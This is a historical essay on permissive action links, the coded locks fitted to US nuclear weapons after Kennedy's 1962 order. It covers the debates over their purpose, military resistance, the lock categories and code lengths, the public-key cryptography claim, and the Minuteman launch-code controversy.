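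The order did not apply to bombers and missiles based in the United States. Even in Europe, Wiesner's program had no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon whose small size presented special difficulties. Some of the missiles and bombs would have to rely on mechanical locks or secure storage for an essential plug instead of Wilkes's kind of switch.

The order also required the Secretary of Defense to submit a schedule for installing the devices "at the earliest feasible time", after consulting the Secretary of State about the political problems of having both American and allied weapons in Europe. It directed the AEC to carry out urgent research on more advanced locks, which made possible a settlement between the laboratories. The AEC's military division gave Sandia primary responsibility, and Sandia adapted the tamper-resistant concept that Livermore had been developing.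 The memorandum did not address Taylor's last question, which was who would hold the codes.

The AEC expected the program to finish in August 1964 and to cost about $23 million, including $10.7 million in the fiscal year that began in July 1962. The money was to come from a supplementary appropriation to the AEC's own budget. The armed services, which had declined to pay for Sandia's safer control box, therefore did not have to buy the locks.

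The Joint Committee's support counted for more than it would have in an ordinary dispute over military equipment, because the committee oversaw the budget of the agency that would build the locks. It could press for the locks but could not order the Pentagon to accept them. Kennedy had the authority to impose tighter control, and he had his own reasons for wanting it, as he was reconsidering NATO's whole reliance on nuclear weapons.

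The order probably came quickly because a prototype already existed. When Iklé called for a lock inside the warhead in 1958, a president who liked the idea would have had little to buy. In 1962 Wiesner could give Kennedy a price and a completion date for each program. Wilkes had invented the switch before Agnew left for Europe, so the engineers were not as quick as Holifield recalled when he told Lemnitzer that the laboratories had started developing the device after the committee came home and talked to the AEC.

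### Holifield's second thoughts

Holifield supported the order but told Lemnitzer in September that the government had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated" by putting locks on weapons aboard American ships and under solely American control. He thought locks on these weapons were unnecessary and might cause delay. The committee had warned Kennedy in writing against fitting locks to every weapon system before anyone had experience of operating them. Lemnitzer, who was about to take over NATO's military command, had similar worries.

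Officials from the White House, State and Defense had told the committee that the United States must treat its own forces and its allies' forces uniformly in its nuclear plans. One of Holifield's objections was to this principle. He gave the example of two-stage, or thermonuclear, weapons, which the government had decided not to assign to allied alert forces and had then removed from American alert units as well. He wanted the locks used "in a discriminatory way", to guard against spies and saboteurs where foreigners surrounded the weapons.

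Shortly before Kennedy signed the order, the committee's members again asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the bombs on allied aircraft, according to the Archive's guide as reprinted by OpEdNews. The committee had gone to Europe over this question, and locks would not settle it, because a bomb that a German pilot could not arm would still be on a German aircraft. Holifield told Lemnitzer that most of Congress wrongly believed the law was being followed. He thought the government should consider changing the law instead of letting what he called an "illegal fiction" develop.

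## Were the locks meant to restrain allies or to prevent accidents?

Holifield and Kennedy could disagree about which weapons needed coded locks because people at the time gave at least five reasons for wanting them. A lock might keep an allied government or pilot from using an American bomb, or help satisfy the law on custody. It might stop American troops from firing without orders and give the President firmer control of a limited war in Europe. Some people also thought it would make accidents less likely.

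The best evidence of what the White House intended is Wiesner's memorandum to Kennedy of 29 May 1962, which accompanies *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

### What Wiesner told Kennedy

Wiesner wrote that the basic question was what the government wanted a lock to accomplish. He listed four possible objectives, in order of technical difficulty:

- protecting a weapon against one "psychotic" individual;
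- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a period of high tension or in combat;
- making sure that a weapon would be useless to an organized group or a foreign power that seized it by force.

Preventing accidents is not on the list.

Wiesner asked what the best available equipment could do and how quickly the AEC could install it, without choosing among these objectives. He thought the equipment would give "probably decisive" protection against a disturbed individual and would certainly deter the forces holding the weapons from using them without authority. He thought designers could not fully guard against seizure, however, without more research. He left the legal requirements out of his review. By his account, then, the equipment was best suited to restraining people who already held the weapons, whether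 they were allied or American.

The AEC estimated the cost and completion date of five programs:

| Alternative | Weapons covered | Total cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick reaction alert (four per squadron) | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British aircraft and missiles based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
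| III | All weapons for allied forces, with no exception for Britain | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
| IV | All weapons for allied forces, and those of American forces committed to NATO, except American systems based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| V | As in IV, but including American systems based in Britain and attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

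Alternative III would have been enough if Kennedy had wanted only to restrain allies, because it covered every weapon meant for them. He chose Alternative V, which cost another $13.2 million, so more than half of the money would go to locks on weapons for American forces. Those weapons included bombs on aircraft carriers, where no allied pilot could take them.

Kennedy did not explain the choice in his order. The National Security Archive's guide, as reprinted by OpEdNews, suggests that the government ruled out the smallest program "perhaps because it was considered to be inequitable". That guess is reasonable, given the officials' insistence on uniform treatment. An ally would probably have resented a lock on its own bombs if the American squadron at the next base had none. It is harder to see why an ally would have cared about carriers. The aim of preventing unauthorized use by any force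 in a crisis accounts for including both.

Wiesner's memorandum also gave Kennedy little reason to choose a smaller program. Wiesner called the cost relatively small, and Alternatives IV and V would have cost the same in the first fiscal year. He reported general agreement that the locks would not make the weapons inherently less reliable. If necessary, the government could restore the existing state of readiness by giving the combination to the American custodian in the field. Wiesner also went well beyond the problem of allied aircraft in Europe by recommending an improved electronic lock in all future weapons, so that the option would always exist.

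### Allies and the custody law

Some later writers nevertheless name the allies as the first concern. Bellovin (2004), a computer security researcher, lists enemy countries, terrorists, American troops and allies as possible unauthorized users in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, and calls the allies "the original motivation". He points out that the Second World War was a recent memory, that the Soviet Union was extremely afraid of the Germans, and that Greece and Turkey were hostile to each other. He drew on Peter Stein and Peter Feaver's *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), which likewise traces the locks to the Joint Committee's tour and its alarm at the loaded allied aircraft.

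Stevens, a laboratory insider, supports this reading. He says use control became a serious concern in the late 1950s, when people realized that sending weapons to allied countries brought new risks of deliberate unauthorized use.

Holifield was certainly thinking mainly of the allies, and so was Agnew when he proposed the lock to the committee. But "original" is too strong if it refers to the idea itself, because Iklé made his proposal two years before the tour, and the disturbed individual he worried about could just as well have been an American.

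The decision to begin with Europe is also some evidence that concern about allies mattered. The United States had nuclear weapons at forward bases in the Pacific, but the 1962 order did not cover them. No Asian ally had an arrangement like NATO's, in which allied pilots stood ready to carry American bombs. However, Europe was also where American officers were most likely to face an attack they believed they could not stop without nuclear weapons. The decision could therefore also reflect fear that a commander would fire too soon.

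The custody law explains why Congress took up the matter, but it does not explain well why a lock was chosen. In July 1961, John Pender, a State Department lawyer, reviewed a paper by Marvin Stern, who led the first of the Pentagon's three studies. Stern proposed an "interlock" that would keep a weapon inactive until someone with the key released it. According to the Archive's guide on OpEdNews, Pender doubted that such a device would resolve the dispute with the Joint Committee, because it could not stop someone from seizing a weapon or getting access to it. But he thought it would probably remove the main motive for seizing one.

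Pender's doubts are more persuasive because he had reason to want a device that settled the legal question. The State Department had to defend the claim that American custody was still adequate, and according to another part of the guide, reprinted by OpEdNews, key Pentagon officials thought the actual procedures at nuclear sites were none of the department's business.

Six weeks after Kennedy signed the order, General Maxwell Taylor summarized the legal position for him in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21*. The executive branch accepted that the President could not transfer nuclear weapons to allies in peacetime without a treaty or an agreement approved by both houses of Congress. The President could, however, make weapons available to an American commander while withholding the decision to use them, and a lock gave him a physical means of withholding it.

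### Commanders who might not wait

Pender was more disturbed by a second paper, in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that custody and control were satisfactory. The President and the Bomb's *Atomic Stockpiles Memorandum* (2018), an entry in an online collection on presidential nuclear authority, quotes his reaction. He felt that units in the field would use their weapons "when and how they see fit", almost automatically, if they thought they were under attack. This was his impression of the paper's general tone, and he was also arguing for the State Department to have a larger say. Still, his reaction shows that an official working on the locks in 1961 was worried about American commanders as well as allies.

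Stern's proposal dealt with only part of this problem. He thought a mechanical interlock could prevent unauthorized use but would not stop commanders in the field from using nuclear weapons prematurely. An electronic interlock might, and Pender particularly liked the possibility that someone, perhaps the President himself, could release it from a distance. That technology was still some years away.

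The Berlin crisis made the matter urgent. On 31 August 1961, less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, Kennedy asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to have General Partridge's group look at ways to strengthen control over nuclear weapons in NATO Europe during the crisis. Kennedy wanted to decide for himself whether a battle over Berlin became a nuclear war, and a local commander could take that decision away from him by firing one nuclear weapon.

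The Joint Committee shared some of this concern. In the spring of 1962, according to the guide on OpEdNews, its members recommended moving weapons farther back from the front so that commanders being overrun by a stronger conventional force would not decide on their own to fire them. The Davy Crockett was an obvious example of the danger. The guide also notes that three soldiers could operate this small nuclear gun, which had a range of 2.4 miles, and that officials worried about "unauthorized firing" in a crisis. But the lock was too heavy for it, so the order gave the least protection to one of the weapons most likely to be near the fighting.

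The Archive therefore reads the order more broadly than Bellovin does. According to its guide, the locks were meant to prevent unauthorized use by both American and allied forces, including premature use in a crisis. A National Security Archive headline also pairs "an ally seizing a weapon" with "a psychotic attempt to fire one". The two readings conflict as explanations of Kennedy's decision. The Archive's is better supported, because Wiesner's list and the coverage of Alternative V both include American forces. Bellovin, Stein and Feaver are more convincing about how the locks got onto the political agenda in 1960.

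Some accounts also mention fear of General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC from 1957 to 1964. Bellovin quotes a general who used to worry that Power "was not stable" and could, under certain conditions, launch the force. Bellovin identifies the general as Lauris Norstad, Power's deputy, but this must be a mistake, because Norstad was NATO's commander for most of those years. The worry may well have been genuine, but it can hardly explain an order that left out SAC's bombers and missiles in the United States. In August 1963 the Pentagon was still waiting to consider a feasibility report before deciding on locks for Minuteman, the new long-range missile, according to The President and the Bomb's *Permissive Link for Minuteman*.

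### The case for accidents

Accidental war was a common topic in public debate. In September 1961 Kennedy told the United Nations that everyone lived under a nuclear sword of Damocles, and that accident, miscalculation or madness could cut the thread. Officials often mentioned accidents and unauthorized use together, as Holifield had in his letter to Kennedy. Stern went further and gave accidents as one reason for his interlock. According to the guide on OpEdNews, he thought there was a "finite probability" of an accidental detonation and that even a mechanical device would contribute to safety.

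Kennedy's order does not look like a response to accidents. In January 1961, within days of his inauguration, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. A program to prevent accidents would surely have included such bombers, but the order covered none of those based in the United States. Stevens records that Kennedy issued a separate memorandum on nuclear weapon safety. He writes that the lock program was meant from the start to control the use of weapons rather than to protect them from accidents.

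Stern was right that a lock can add some safety. While locked, it interrupts a circuit that the weapon needs to arm. But it cannot keep the high explosive from going off and scattering plutonium. It also stops helping once the crew has released it, and an armed bomber can crash on its way to a target as easily as on a training flight.

Restraining people and preventing accidents also require different designs. A lock must stop a person who may try to work out the code, so the code has to be secret. A safety switch must stay open through heat, impact and stray electricity. In later weapons, it closes only when it receives a particular electrical pattern, which designers chose because an accident was extremely unlikely to produce it. Bellovin was struck to find that this pattern is unclassified, but keeping it secret would not make an accident less likely to produce it.

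### Separate switches and separate departments

From the earliest discussions of the locks, Sandia insisted that safety features must remain independent of use control. The two could not share hardware inside the weapon, and Sandia assigned them to different research and development organizations.

Stevens explains the rule mainly by timing. Both devices are switches that normally stand open in the warhead's arming circuits, but they should close at different times. A lock's switch should close as soon as practicable after an authorized order arrives, so that the force is ready to act, while a safety switch should close as late as practicable, after a crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target in wartime. If one switch did both jobs, it would have to close early to satisfy the commanders, leaving the weapon without that protection against accidents for the rest of its journey.

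The rule is a little surprising, since the first locks grew out of a safety switch. The division between departments cannot have been complete at first, because when Olson advised the Pentagon's three studies of the locks, he also ran a group whose staff advised the military's safety studies.

Years later, the Air Force and Stevens disagreed over a bomb that had both a lock and safety switches. The B61-5 was the first weapon with Sandia's improved safety hardware, and NATO kept it on quick reaction alert aboard aging F-4 fighters. One of its safety switches needed a signal separate from the lock's code, and the F-4 had no equipment to send that signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send it from the ground when they entered the code, which he understood they did as late as practicable. The Air Force preferred to do without the switch from loading onward, so the aircraft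 stood alert with one of the bomb's two safety features out of use.

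## How does a permissive action link work?

When a loading crew on a NATO airfield entered the B61-5's code, a switch closed in the bomb's arming circuits. Once that switch is closed, a weapon with a PAL is as ready as one without. Closing the switch does not fire the weapon, and anyone who knows the code still needs permission to fire.

### Who holds the number

A lock restrains only people without its combination. In the White House papers on Memorandum 160, Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold the combinations, so the government could choose whom to restrain. If the American custodian kept the combination at the base, the lock would stop an allied pilot or a thief but not the custodian. Keeping it at a distant headquarters would restrain the custodian too, but an attack that destroyed the headquarters or its radios could leave working weapons unusable.

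Wiesner called this a "communication and management problem" that could be very simple or very complex. He thought the simplest form of the system would work wherever a headquarters could transmit a "go code". Any headquarters that controlled its weapons presumably had to be able to do that already.

Cotter and Smith later joined American officers in Europe to devise a system for managing the codes and releasing them on the President's order. According to the Department of Defense's 1996 manual, NATO commanders send an allied unit authority for its mission, while American commanders send the American custodians authority to transfer and release the weapon. The custodians hand over the weapon only when a valid order has come by both routes.

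Bellovin explains that the card the President carries and the briefcase known as the "football" contain authorization codes, which show that an order is genuine, rather than the PAL codes that unlock the weapons. Air bases hold the PAL codes in encrypted form. Bellovin conjectures that the order itself could include the key for decrypting them.

Some mechanical locks had four-digit combinations designed so that two people could each know half. This extended the two-man rule to the code, since neither person could open the lock alone and a spy would have to compromise both. The protection was weak, however, because someone who knew two of the digits had only a hundred combinations left to try.

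### From combination locks to Category D

The mechanical combination locks in Wiesner's program were a stopgap for certain bombs. Each lock covered the socket for the arming plug. Custodians would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for some short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes that could destroy their contents.

The stopgap mechanical locks stayed in use for a long time. The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) lists them on artillery shells, on the Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles, and on demolition charges. The demolition charges are surprising, because Wilkes had invented the coded switch for them. The list may date from after 1975, its archive date, because it mentions the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977. It describes five-digit combinations, though other accounts describe three or four digits.

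A mechanical lock blocked access to part of the weapon, and someone had to open it by hand at each weapon. The first electromechanical switch, later called Category A, put the lock into the weapon's circuits. The crew plugged in a portable box and entered a four-digit code. The State Department lists this switch on the Pershing missile.

Stevens notes that a crew had to operate the Category A switch on the ground, before committing the weapon to its target. The equipment's batteries and chargers also became unreliable, and two Sandia engineers took over from Cotter and Smith in Europe to help the troops with the hardware and procedures.

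Unlocking on the ground suited missiles, which stay there until they are fired. It was much less suitable for bombs, because the crew would have had to unlock them before take-off, perhaps hours before a final order. Category B solved this with a cockpit controller, so an aircraft could take off with its bombs still locked. Staff could also check the code, relock the weapon and change the code, which they needed to do once a crew had seen it. Unlocking in flight required the controller, which the B-1 bomber lacked, apparently to save money.

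Category A and B links each accepted a single four-digit code. If a hundred weapons shared a code, an order to release one would disclose the code for the other ninety-nine. Giving each weapon its own code would avoid this, but a headquarters under attack might then have to transmit a hundred codes. Wiesner had foreseen in 1962 that separate codes would complicate communications.

Category D eased the problem by accepting any of six codes, each with six digits. Commanders could give a group of weapons a common code and release that group with one message, while the rest stayed locked. Engineers designed the switch for the Lance missile, and the State Department's list also shows it on two versions of the B61 bomb and two artillery shells. Other codes let crews disable the weapon or train without unlocking it.

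Some accounts also describe a Category C, with a six-digit code and a limit on wrong guesses, but most leave it out. It may have been only a later model of Category B. The newest type that Bellovin described in 2004, Category F, contains a microprocessor and takes a twelve-digit code.

### The odds of a guess

The longer codes and the limit on tries both protect against guessing. A code of *n* digits has 10^*n* possible values. If the code is random and an intruder makes *k* different guesses, the chance that one is right is *k*/10^*n*.

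If the lock allowed ten tries, a number chosen only for illustration, the chance of guessing a four-digit code would be 10/10,000, or one in a thousand. With twelve digits, it would be 10/1,000,000,000,000, or one in a hundred billion.

Category D falls in between. Its six valid codes make a lucky guess about six times as likely, so ten tries at a six-digit code have roughly a 60 in 1,000,000 chance of success, or one in 17,000. That is still much safer than a single four-digit code, because the two extra digits more than offset the risk added by having several codes, which allow weapons to be released in groups.

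A longer code also protects better against an insider who knows half of it. With ten tries, that insider has a one in ten chance of guessing the rest of a four-digit code, but only a one in a hundred thousand chance with a twelve-digit code. All these figures assume that someone picked the number at random, and they mean little if an officer chose one that was easy to remember.

The limit on tries can put a weapon out of action. According to Bellovin, newer weapons disable themselves permanently after too many wrong codes, and the factory then has to rebuild them. A tired crew could trigger this by mistake in a war, or a saboteur could trigger it deliberately. The US Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) requires protection against "denial of authorized use" as well as against deliberate unauthorized use. A longer code also helps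 with this problem, because designers can safely allow more wrong tries before the weapon disables itself. Even a thousand tries at a twelve-digit code would have only a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

### Disabling a weapon

Limiting guesses at the code won't help if an enemy captures a weapon and has plenty of time to work on it. The Defense Department's manual therefore claims only that a PAL will "delay" a deliberate unauthorized detonation.

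In the early 1960s, the military planned to destroy nuclear weapons to prevent their capture. Under a manual drafted in 1961, troops about to be overrun would set off explosive charges fastened to the outside of the weapons, or burn the weapons as a last resort. Stevens later watched troops rehearse this at sites across Europe. Their efficiency impressed him, but on reflection he was troubled by how much damage carrying out the plan would do to the surroundings. The Army had raised the same concern in 1964, and Sandia offered to develop a system that would fire the charges at intervals instead of all at once. The Army did not accept the offer, but Sandia later tested prototypes.

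Custodians of later weapons had a less violent option. The 1996 manual describes "command disablement", which disables critical parts of the warhead when someone activates it. It also describes active protection systems, which may detect tampering and disable the warhead automatically. Wiesner had asked for research on something of this kind in 1962.

### Locks outside the warhead

Some American nuclear forces have coded controls that are not PALs. Bombers have a Code Enable System, which requires a code before the crew can prearm the bombs or cruise missiles on board. Land-based intercontinental missiles have a Positive Enable System, which requires a code before launch. The Defense Department classes both as features of the weapon system, but the PAL as part of the warhead's design. Ballistic missile submarines had no comparable system until 1997.

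A PAL travels with the warhead, so it still protects a weapon stolen from its base, while a control in the launch system mainly restrains the crew. A weapon can have both. When B-1 bombers stood alert, ground staff unlocked the PALs before take-off, but the crew still could not use the weapons until they received a separate code for the aircraft's own system.

A modern bomb also needs the unique signal, an unclassified electrical pattern that closes its safety switch. The signal shows that a person meant to arm the weapon but, unlike a PAL code, does not show that the person had authority to do so.

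### Did the locks lead to public-key cryptography?

In 1993 Jim Frazer, a retired senior cryptographer at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, claimed that Kennedy's order in Memorandum 160 had been the basis for the agency's secret invention of public-key cryptography in the 1960s. Martin Hellman and two colleagues at Stanford are usually credited with the idea, which they published in 1976.

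In conventional cryptography, the sender and receiver share a secret key. In a public-key system, each person has two keys, one to publish and one to keep secret. Anyone can use the published key to encrypt a message that only the holder of the secret key can read. The secret key can also produce a digital signature, which anyone can check but nobody else can forge. A missile crew could use such a signature to verify an order without holding a secret that would let them forge one, and the commander could not later deny sending it.

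Frazer spoke at an event in honor of Gus Simmons, a Sandia mathematician who worked on the control of nuclear weapons and wrote a history of the PAL. Simmons agreed with him, but about five minutes earlier he had told the audience that he first learned of public-key cryptography from a column in *Scientific American*. That would be odd if the locks had given rise to the technique in the 1960s, because Simmons was one of Sandia's leading experts on them.

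The claim prompted one of Bellovin's colleagues to request the memorandum from the Kennedy Library. In the copy of the White House papers that the library first released, long deletions surround Wiesner's remark that the locks would "deter unauthorized use" by military forces. Peterson (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, reported a lecture in which Bellovin strongly emphasized the word "deter". Bellovin thought it implied a way to prove afterwards who had ordered a weapon's use, and suspected this was the "crucial seed" of the NSA's invention.

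One word is weak evidence for this claim. A lock deters people simply because they cannot open it, and Wiesner was describing a switch with a preset number. Bellovin (1999) told a cryptography mailing list that nothing in the declassified part of the memorandum supported the claim. In 2004 he added that he had found no sign of public-key methods in the locks, whose codes are far too short for any known public-key method. Engineers built a prototype PAL that used public-key cryptography in the late 1980s, but the government did not deploy it.

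Internal NSA lectures from 1981, now partly declassified, also count against Frazer's claim. The lecturer described public-key cryptography as an outgrowth of private interest, listed its drawbacks, and said that the agency was not yet ready to accept it as "a wave of the future". This would be strange if the agency had invented the technique more than a decade earlier. However, the lecturer may not have known about secret work on nuclear codes, and the censors removed some of the text on this topic.

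Bellovin suggests, more cautiously, that the need to authenticate nuclear orders led the NSA to invent digital signatures, even though British government cryptographers have a better-documented claim to the rest of public-key cryptography. This is possible, since the locks certainly created a need to distribute secret numbers safely and recognize genuine orders. But conventional cryptography could have met much of that need, and no document released so far shows that the NSA used anything else to meet it.

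More documents may not settle the question soon. The government has published the number of digits in several of the codes and the names of the weapons that used them, but it still keeps secret the designs of use-control devices and any weaknesses in them. The US Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026), an order dated 5 August, places this information in two restricted categories, Sigma 14 and Sigma 15, and sets rules for who may see it and how staff must mark, store, send and destroy it.

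## Why did the armed services resist the locks?

The leaders of the armed services worried less about a thief arming a weapon than about a soldier who had valid orders but couldn't arm it because he had never received the code to unlock it. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines all opposed the locks, as did General Power at SAC and General Norstad at NATO. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that one device was unlikely to make weapons both safer and quicker to use. They considered the weapons in Europe "adequately safe, within the limits of the operational requirements imposed on them", so they saw little reason to give up readiness.

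### The Joint Chiefs' case

General Lemnitzer told the Joint Committee in September 1962 that he was uneasy about fitting locks to weapons that were strictly in American custody. He spoke in a closed session, and the National Security Archive has published the transcript. Kennedy had already signed the order, so Lemnitzer did not attack the locks outright. He said they served a useful purpose in certain areas, and he wanted above all to keep other countries' nationals from misusing the weapons.

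Lemnitzer feared that American troops would be unable to use their weapons in a war because a nuclear explosion had destroyed a headquarters or communications had failed. He said everyone knew that communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous". A device that was "hurried through" could leave the forces "disarmed in effect". The Navy could make the same argument more strongly for its submarines, which were harder to reach by radio.

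NATO's weakness on the ground made this more serious, because in a short war a unit might not have time to wait for a missing code. Lemnitzer thought the central front needed at least 30 divisions. Norstad's latest estimate put the actual number at a little over 26, some of them under strength. McNamara was still pressing the allies to store enough supplies to fight for longer than a week or ten days. Representative Westland recalled hearing that without enough tactical nuclear weapons, NATO's forces would be pushed out of Europe in a couple of weeks.

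The locks could also disable many more weapons than the laboratories were willing to lose to faulty parts. Their goal allowed one dud in a hundred. If a war cut off one unit in ten (an illustrative figure) from the headquarters that held its code, the locks would disable ten times that many.

The Chiefs could also point out that other measures were already working. In his memorandum, published with the White House order, Wiesner conceded that the available equipment "leaves something to be desired" and that the government had at least partly dealt with the danger from a single disturbed individual. Holifield told Lemnitzer that a recent inspection had found the security of NATO's weapons greatly improved, with more attention to the training and emotional stability of the American custodians.

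A weakness in the argument about communications is that a unit that has lost touch with its headquarters cannot receive an order to fire either. General Partridge's group had noted that commanders in Europe were not to fire without specific authority. If headquarters could send the code with the order, a commander who obeyed that rule would lose little by having a lock.

The objection is much stronger where a commander already had authority to fire on his own, as Eisenhower had allowed for air defense, or where the order arrived but the unlocking equipment failed. In other cases, the Chiefs were in effect asking that commanders keep the ability to fire without orders, the ability that had disturbed Pender at the State Department.

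Wiesner's fallback was to give the combination to the American custodian in a crisis. This should have met much of Lemnitzer's objection, since Lemnitzer mainly wanted to restrain allies. But someone would still have to decide to release the combination before the headquarters or its radios were lost.

### A less offensive name

The locks also offended officers, because a coded lock implied that an officer might mutiny even after the military had screened him for reliability and made him work under the two-man rule. Air Force officers had already resented it when Sandia's engineers called their sensing switches "goofproofers", and those switches guarded only against honest mistakes.

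This probably explains why the services had insisted on changing "prescribed" to "permissive" in the device's name. "Prescribed" suggests that superiors dictate what an officer may do, while "permissive" suggests that the device lets him act. Some accounts describe the new name as a way to appease the services, which is consistent with the services having demanded it.

### Flat batteries and resentful troops

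The Chiefs were right to worry about rushed equipment, as the first locks had trouble with their batteries and chargers. Stevens's account does not contradict Wiesner's assurance that the weapons themselves would be as reliable as before. But a custodian with a flat battery could not enter the code, and even a working weapon could not be used in battle while it was locked.

Gene Ives and Ken Flynn, the two Sandia engineers who dealt with this in Europe, reported faults to the designers in Albuquerque, who changed the equipment. According to Stevens, they also calmed some of the extreme resentment they met among the military. He thought Sandia gained a great deal by trusting engineers to work almost alone amid disputes over money and jurisdiction, where other organizations would have referred each problem up the chain of command.

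Stevens worked at Sandia and was not directly involved in this episode. He gives no failure rates, so it is impossible to say how many weapons would have stayed locked had war come in those years. His account does suggest that the engineers could correct the faults without removing the locks.

A unit could also lose its weapons because they had no locks. Some weapons in Europe had locks by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the President's permission. Locks would have let Kennedy prevent a launch and still make the missiles usable again later.

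### What the locks offered commanders

The services eventually accepted the locks because they gave commanders some freedom to disperse weapons. An enemy can easily destroy or capture weapons kept together at a few storage sites, so a commander will want to scatter them when tension rises. But scattering unlocked weapons puts more of them in the hands of small units, farther from supervision, and a cautious president might refuse to allow it until too late. If the weapons have locks, the president can allow dispersal early and still withhold the codes.

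The Chiefs' claim that no device could improve both safety and readiness therefore looks too simple. A lock may delay a crew by some minutes when firing, but it can save much more time if it allows the weapons to leave their bunkers sooner. The services had some evidence of this by 1962, when Kennedy resumed deliveries of weapons for allied forces as plans for the locks took shape.

### Fourteen years

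Wiesner had told Kennedy that installation could be complete by August 1964. Stevens reports that the Air Force units guarding one type of missile had their kits about seven months after the money became available, which he considers remarkable. The program received the government's highest priority on 22 March 1963, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

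The plan had changed by the time it was due to finish. President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, an online collection, lists a letter of 22 July 1964 from the Deputy Secretary of Defense to Bundy about "modified installation" of the locks on various weapons. The crash program at Sandia went on for several years.

The more advanced locks that Kennedy had also asked for fared worse. Sandia finished developing them in 1965, then shelved the technology to wait for a customer. The locks needed a weapon to go into, and Stevens says that hardly any really new weapons entered development between 1962 and the late 1960s. The lack of a customer is therefore only weak evidence that the military was hostile.

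In 1974 Greece and Turkey, two allies with American nuclear weapons on their soil, came close to war when Greece intervened in Cyprus and Turkey invaded the island. The OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, part of the Pentagon's official history, describes how the Ford administration angered both countries. Greece withdrew its forces from NATO's military command because Washington would not press Turkey to leave Cyprus. Turkey shut American intelligence sites after Congress cut off its military aid.

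Thomas Reed, who became Secretary of the Air Force in 1976, later wrote that during an armed conflict between two NATO members in 1974, the Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical nuclear weapons had no PALs and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. Reed does not name the countries, but they were probably Greece and Turkey.

The worry returned in mid-1975, as Turkey began closing American bases. According to the National Security Archive, General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said at a White House meeting with President Gerald Ford and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger that the Turks had been behaving "responsibly". The United States was thus relying partly on the restraint of an ally it had just penalized. Holifield's committee had warned about this kind of danger fifteen years earlier, but the Chiefs had judged the weapons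 adequately safe.

Fitting the locks took two more years, so the work was complete in about 1976, fourteen years after Kennedy's order and twelve years later than Wiesner had estimated. Stein and Feaver found that about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had the crude, stopgap mechanical locks in 1981. Both dates can be right if "complete" meant that every weapon had a lock of some kind.

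Resistance explains only part of the delay. The order also covered weapons not yet in Europe, so the job grew with the stockpile there, and the early equipment needed repairs and changes. But these problems do not easily explain twelve extra years in a program that had money and top priority from the start. The services were also slow to accept refits that made older weapons electrically safer, which suggests they were more generally reluctant to take working weapons out of service and alter them.

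### Minuteman and the eight zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles in the United States. The President and the Bomb lists a memorandum of 10 August 1963 in which the Defense Department put off a decision on them. Until 1977, SAC did not require its Minuteman crews to get an unlocking code from outside their bunkers.

The best-known story about the military's resistance comes from Bruce Blair. In a 2004 essay, he alleged that in the years in between, the Air Force had set the unlocking code for Minuteman missiles to 00000000 because it worried more about obstacles to a prompt launch than about an unauthorized one. Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974 and, according to the National Park Service, was a launch officer for ten Minuteman missiles, with backup responsibility for forty more. He later founded Global Zero, which campaigns for the elimination of nuclear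 weapons.

After the story spread in the press, the House Armed Services Committee asked whether it was true. The Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. The launch centers had a panel with eight small wheels for setting digits, and the manual revised in June 1973 listed their normal setting as 00000000. In the launch checklist, a crew member turned a switch on this panel to unlock the missiles, with no step for changing the digits first and no mention of an unlock code. Blair added that crews had to confirm that the wheels were set to zero, and that thousands of former crew members could vouch for this.

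By March 1978 the manual had a new normal setting and a new step, in which the crew entered an unlock code before turning the switch. According to SAC's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, SAC made the change to "eliminate the LCC's [launch control center's] independent launch capability". It removed the enabling code from the center and sent it to the crew only with an authentic launch order.

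This is strong evidence for the substance of Blair's claim. Before 1977, a Minuteman crew could unlock its missiles without a number from higher command, with the wheels set to zero. The Air Force's denial, as reported, does not address this.

It is less certain that the zeros were the actual code. The 1973 manual describes the switch as making a "secure code" available to another panel, which then sent the command to the missiles. The real code may therefore have been stored in the equipment, and the zeros may have been only a setting that let it through. If so, the denial would be literally true but badly misleading, because a code the crew could send by turning a switch would not restrain them.

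Blair's claim about the full period from 1962 to 1977 is weaker, because he served for only part of it and depends on manuals and other people's memories for the rest. The manuals document how the panel worked but not why SAC set it up that way. His accusation that the Air Force violated the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive is also weaker, because that order concerned weapons for NATO and the Pentagon was still undecided about Minuteman fourteen months later.

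The motive for the change in 1977 is better documented. According to Blair, SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer missile crews. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so SAC decided to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. Blair says that crews had already been doing this for years, in breach of the two-man rule. With one officer allowed to sleep, SAC needed another safeguard against the one who was awake, so it installed the code.

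## Why did submarine missiles have no coded control until 1997?

After SAC's change in 1977, a Minuteman crew needed a number from higher command before it could launch. For another twenty years, though, ballistic missile submarines carried everything their officers needed to fire the missiles.

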